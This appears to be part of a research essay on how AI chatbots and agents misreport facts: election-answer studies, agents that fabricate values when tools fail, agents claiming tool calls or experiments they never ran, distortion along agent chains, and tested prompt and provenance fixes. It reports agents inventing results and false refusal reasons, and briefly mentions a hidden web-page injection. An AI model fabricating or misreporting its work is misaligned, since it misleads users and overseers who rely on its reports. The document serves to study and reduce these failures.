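Studies that measure only whether answers are true can't show whether an error came from the source or the assistant. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) describes two studies of chatbot answers about the 2026 US midterm elections. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, found a clear factual error in 5.1%. The difference is hard to interpret because news coverage of the first study didn't give the number of questions or the scoring method. In one of Forum AI's examples, Gemini gave the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania as 3 November, a week after the real deadline. To find out why, an auditor would need the pages that Gemini had read.

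The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact traced one such error. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. One question was how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526 and answered 12,210. As with the travel assistant's refund, the arithmetic was correct but a premise was wrong, because the total included arrivals on 1 August.

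The chatbots usually answered correctly, but several gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. An auditor who looked only for a supporting page might find an old one and accept the answer. Full Fact's chief executive complained that the chatbots gave current and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

AI systems can also leave out warnings they find in their sources. Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots for news from Russian state media under EU sanctions. Playtech's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată* reports that some of the chatbots found pages mentioning the sanctions but didn't always include this information in their answers. The testers explicitly asked for those outlets, so the test doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

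### Agents that contradict or invent tool results

An agent that repeats a wrong tool result, as many did in Yang and colleagues' experiments, is being faithful to a bad source. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose tools return nothing usable. Each of its 1,024 test items requires a value that only a tool can supply, such as an account balance or a flight's status. The model has to call the tool, which always returns something useless, such as an error message, an empty field, a redacted value or a string like "#Zx!!".

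An honest answer reports that the tool failed. Sethi and colleagues count an answer as dishonest if it asserts a value without a warning or invents a reason for refusing, such as a policy against giving out balances. Calling an answer dishonest doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest answers on 14.1% of the 688 items where the tool was supposed to provide the requested value.

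The model's dishonesty depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported an error. With a standard prompt for deployed assistants, the model was never dishonest when the result had the status "error". When the status was "ok" but the value was unusable, the rate of dishonesty ranged from 3.5% for results that broke off early to 45.3% for redacted ones. Apparently, the model can report a failure it is told about but often doesn't infer one from the data. For example, an assistant might correctly report "seat confirmation unavailable" if the reservation system returned an error, but make up a seat number if it returned "ok" and a blank.

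Three other models showed the same general pattern, although all four are now fairly old. Only one of 5,111 answers gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable.

Their automated judge classified some honest refusals as dishonest because it didn't know what the tool could do. In these cases, the tool had never offered the requested information, and the agent honestly gave that as its reason for refusing. A human reviewer rejected all ten of these verdicts in the sample. Anyone auditing refusals therefore needs a description of each tool as well as a log of its results.

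Some agents report results from tools they never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, that ran almost no tools and fabricated tool use in about half of the traces that the researchers could verify. It still scored well on a test of robustness, where it seemed to resist 95% of the errors that experimenters planted in its tool calls, because a corrupted tool call can't mislead an agent that never makes the call.

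The problem also affects AI agents that do research. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. In another study, most of the 114 integrity failures involved work that the agent falsely claimed to have done, or numbers that contradicted its own records. Both kinds of failure would show up in complete logs, but a reader of the finished paper would probably miss them.

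### Claims that pass through several agents

If each agent in a chain preserves a claim 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that the claim is still intact after four steps is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. But errors may not be independent. If all four agents run on the same model and that model always distorts the same 5% of claims, 95% will come through intact however long the chain is. If instead each rewording makes a claim a little harder to read correctly, later agents will distort more than 5% of the claims they receive.

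Cao and Dou's experiment shows departures in both directions. They took claims that a fact-checking dataset lists as neither supported nor contradicted by the available evidence, and passed each one through five agents. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text and had to write a concise "verified" summary, although it had no means of verifying anything. The five agents all ran on the same small open model in some chains and on five different ones in others. The table gives the percentage of claims that were still equivalent to the original, and the percentage we would expect if the first agent's rate applied at every step.

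| After agent | Same model, measured | Same model, expected | Five models, measured | Five models, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 68.9 | 55.8 | 90.3 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 65.8 | 41.7 | 79.3 | 81.8 |
| 4 | 64.0 | 31.2 | 41.6 | 76.5 |
| 5 | 62.7 | 23.3 | 31.3 | 71.6 |

When every agent ran on the same model, most of the damage happened at the first step. These figures are averages over five models, so they may combine models that rewrite heavily and lose the vulnerable claims immediately with models that keep copying. In the mixed chain, 93.5% of claims were intact after the first agent, but almost half of those still intact after the third were lost at the fourth, which ran on Mistral 7B. The order of the models never changed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using Mistral from the effect of coming fourth.

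An operator therefore has to test the whole chain, with the models in the order they will run, rather than extrapolate from a test of one agent. It has to repeat the test after replacing any of the models.

Preserving the wording isn't enough either, because a reader who receives one of these unsupported claims as a "verified" summary may think somebody has checked it. The source can also get lost. In the Radio France example, Gemini attributed a claim about Musk to a Wikipedia page. The page attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled Le Monde article, so the journalists couldn't establish where the claim had come from.

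### What developers' instructions require

Sethi and colleagues read the prompts that nine widely used agent frameworks supply to their models. None includes instructions for what to do when a tool returns an error or an unusable result. They tested three of the prompts, and the share of dishonest answers ranged from 12.1% with smolagents to 24.7% with CrewAI, whose prompt has the most forceful instruction to give a final answer.

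Developers train models to give text from tools a lower priority than instructions from the operator or the user, as Sethi and colleagues note. This protects the traveller if a web page contains a hidden instruction to book a more expensive flight. But the rule only covers which instructions to obey, so an assistant could follow it perfectly and still repeat every claim on the page about fares as fact.

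A developer could, for example, require the assistant to name the source of any claim it hasn't confirmed, keep restrictions such as "on most fares", and give the date of any page more than a year old. An auditor can test these rules more easily than an instruction to be accurate, because the log shows whether the assistant complied.

### Fixes with measured effects

The easiest fix in these studies is a short addition to the prompt. Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed, and listed what counts as a failure. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse. Telling the model to verify the result without giving it a way to report failure reduced the rate only to 6.5%, so the models seem to need an acceptable alternative to answering.

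The status line also helped with the three frameworks' own prompts, though less. With CrewAI's, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on a set of held-out topics. When a model declared a failure, the rest of its answer was honest more than 99% of the time. When it omitted the line, it fabricated almost half the time, so an operator could automatically block answers without the line.

However, every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so these figures don't show how often the status line would lead an assistant to reject a good result. An assistant that kept reporting failures when a traveller's seat was confirmed would serve her badly, even if it never falsely claimed success.

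Software could also convert silent failures into explicit errors before they reach the model. If the reservation system returns "ok" with an empty seat field, a few lines of code can change the status to "error". Sethi and colleagues' results suggest that this would prevent most fabrication, but they haven't tested it.

Cao and Dou tested one form of provenance record in chains of agents. Each agent received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return all of these in a fixed format. In single-model chains, 97.0% of claims were still equivalent to the original after five agents, compared with 62.7% without the record. The share of unsupported detail in the final text fell from 31% to 2%.

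Part of this effect may come from the format, since giving the claim its own field makes the model more likely to copy it. A test with the same fields but no source information would show how much that information contributes. The agents also altered or dropped part of the record in 6% to 16% of outputs, depending on the stage. An operator can avoid this by having ordinary software carry the record between agents, so no model has to retype it.

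If the booking agent's message had reached the assistant with the status "requested, not confirmed" and the airline's reply attached, the assistant could have told the traveller that the seat wasn't confirmed, though the traveller still wouldn't have had a seat.
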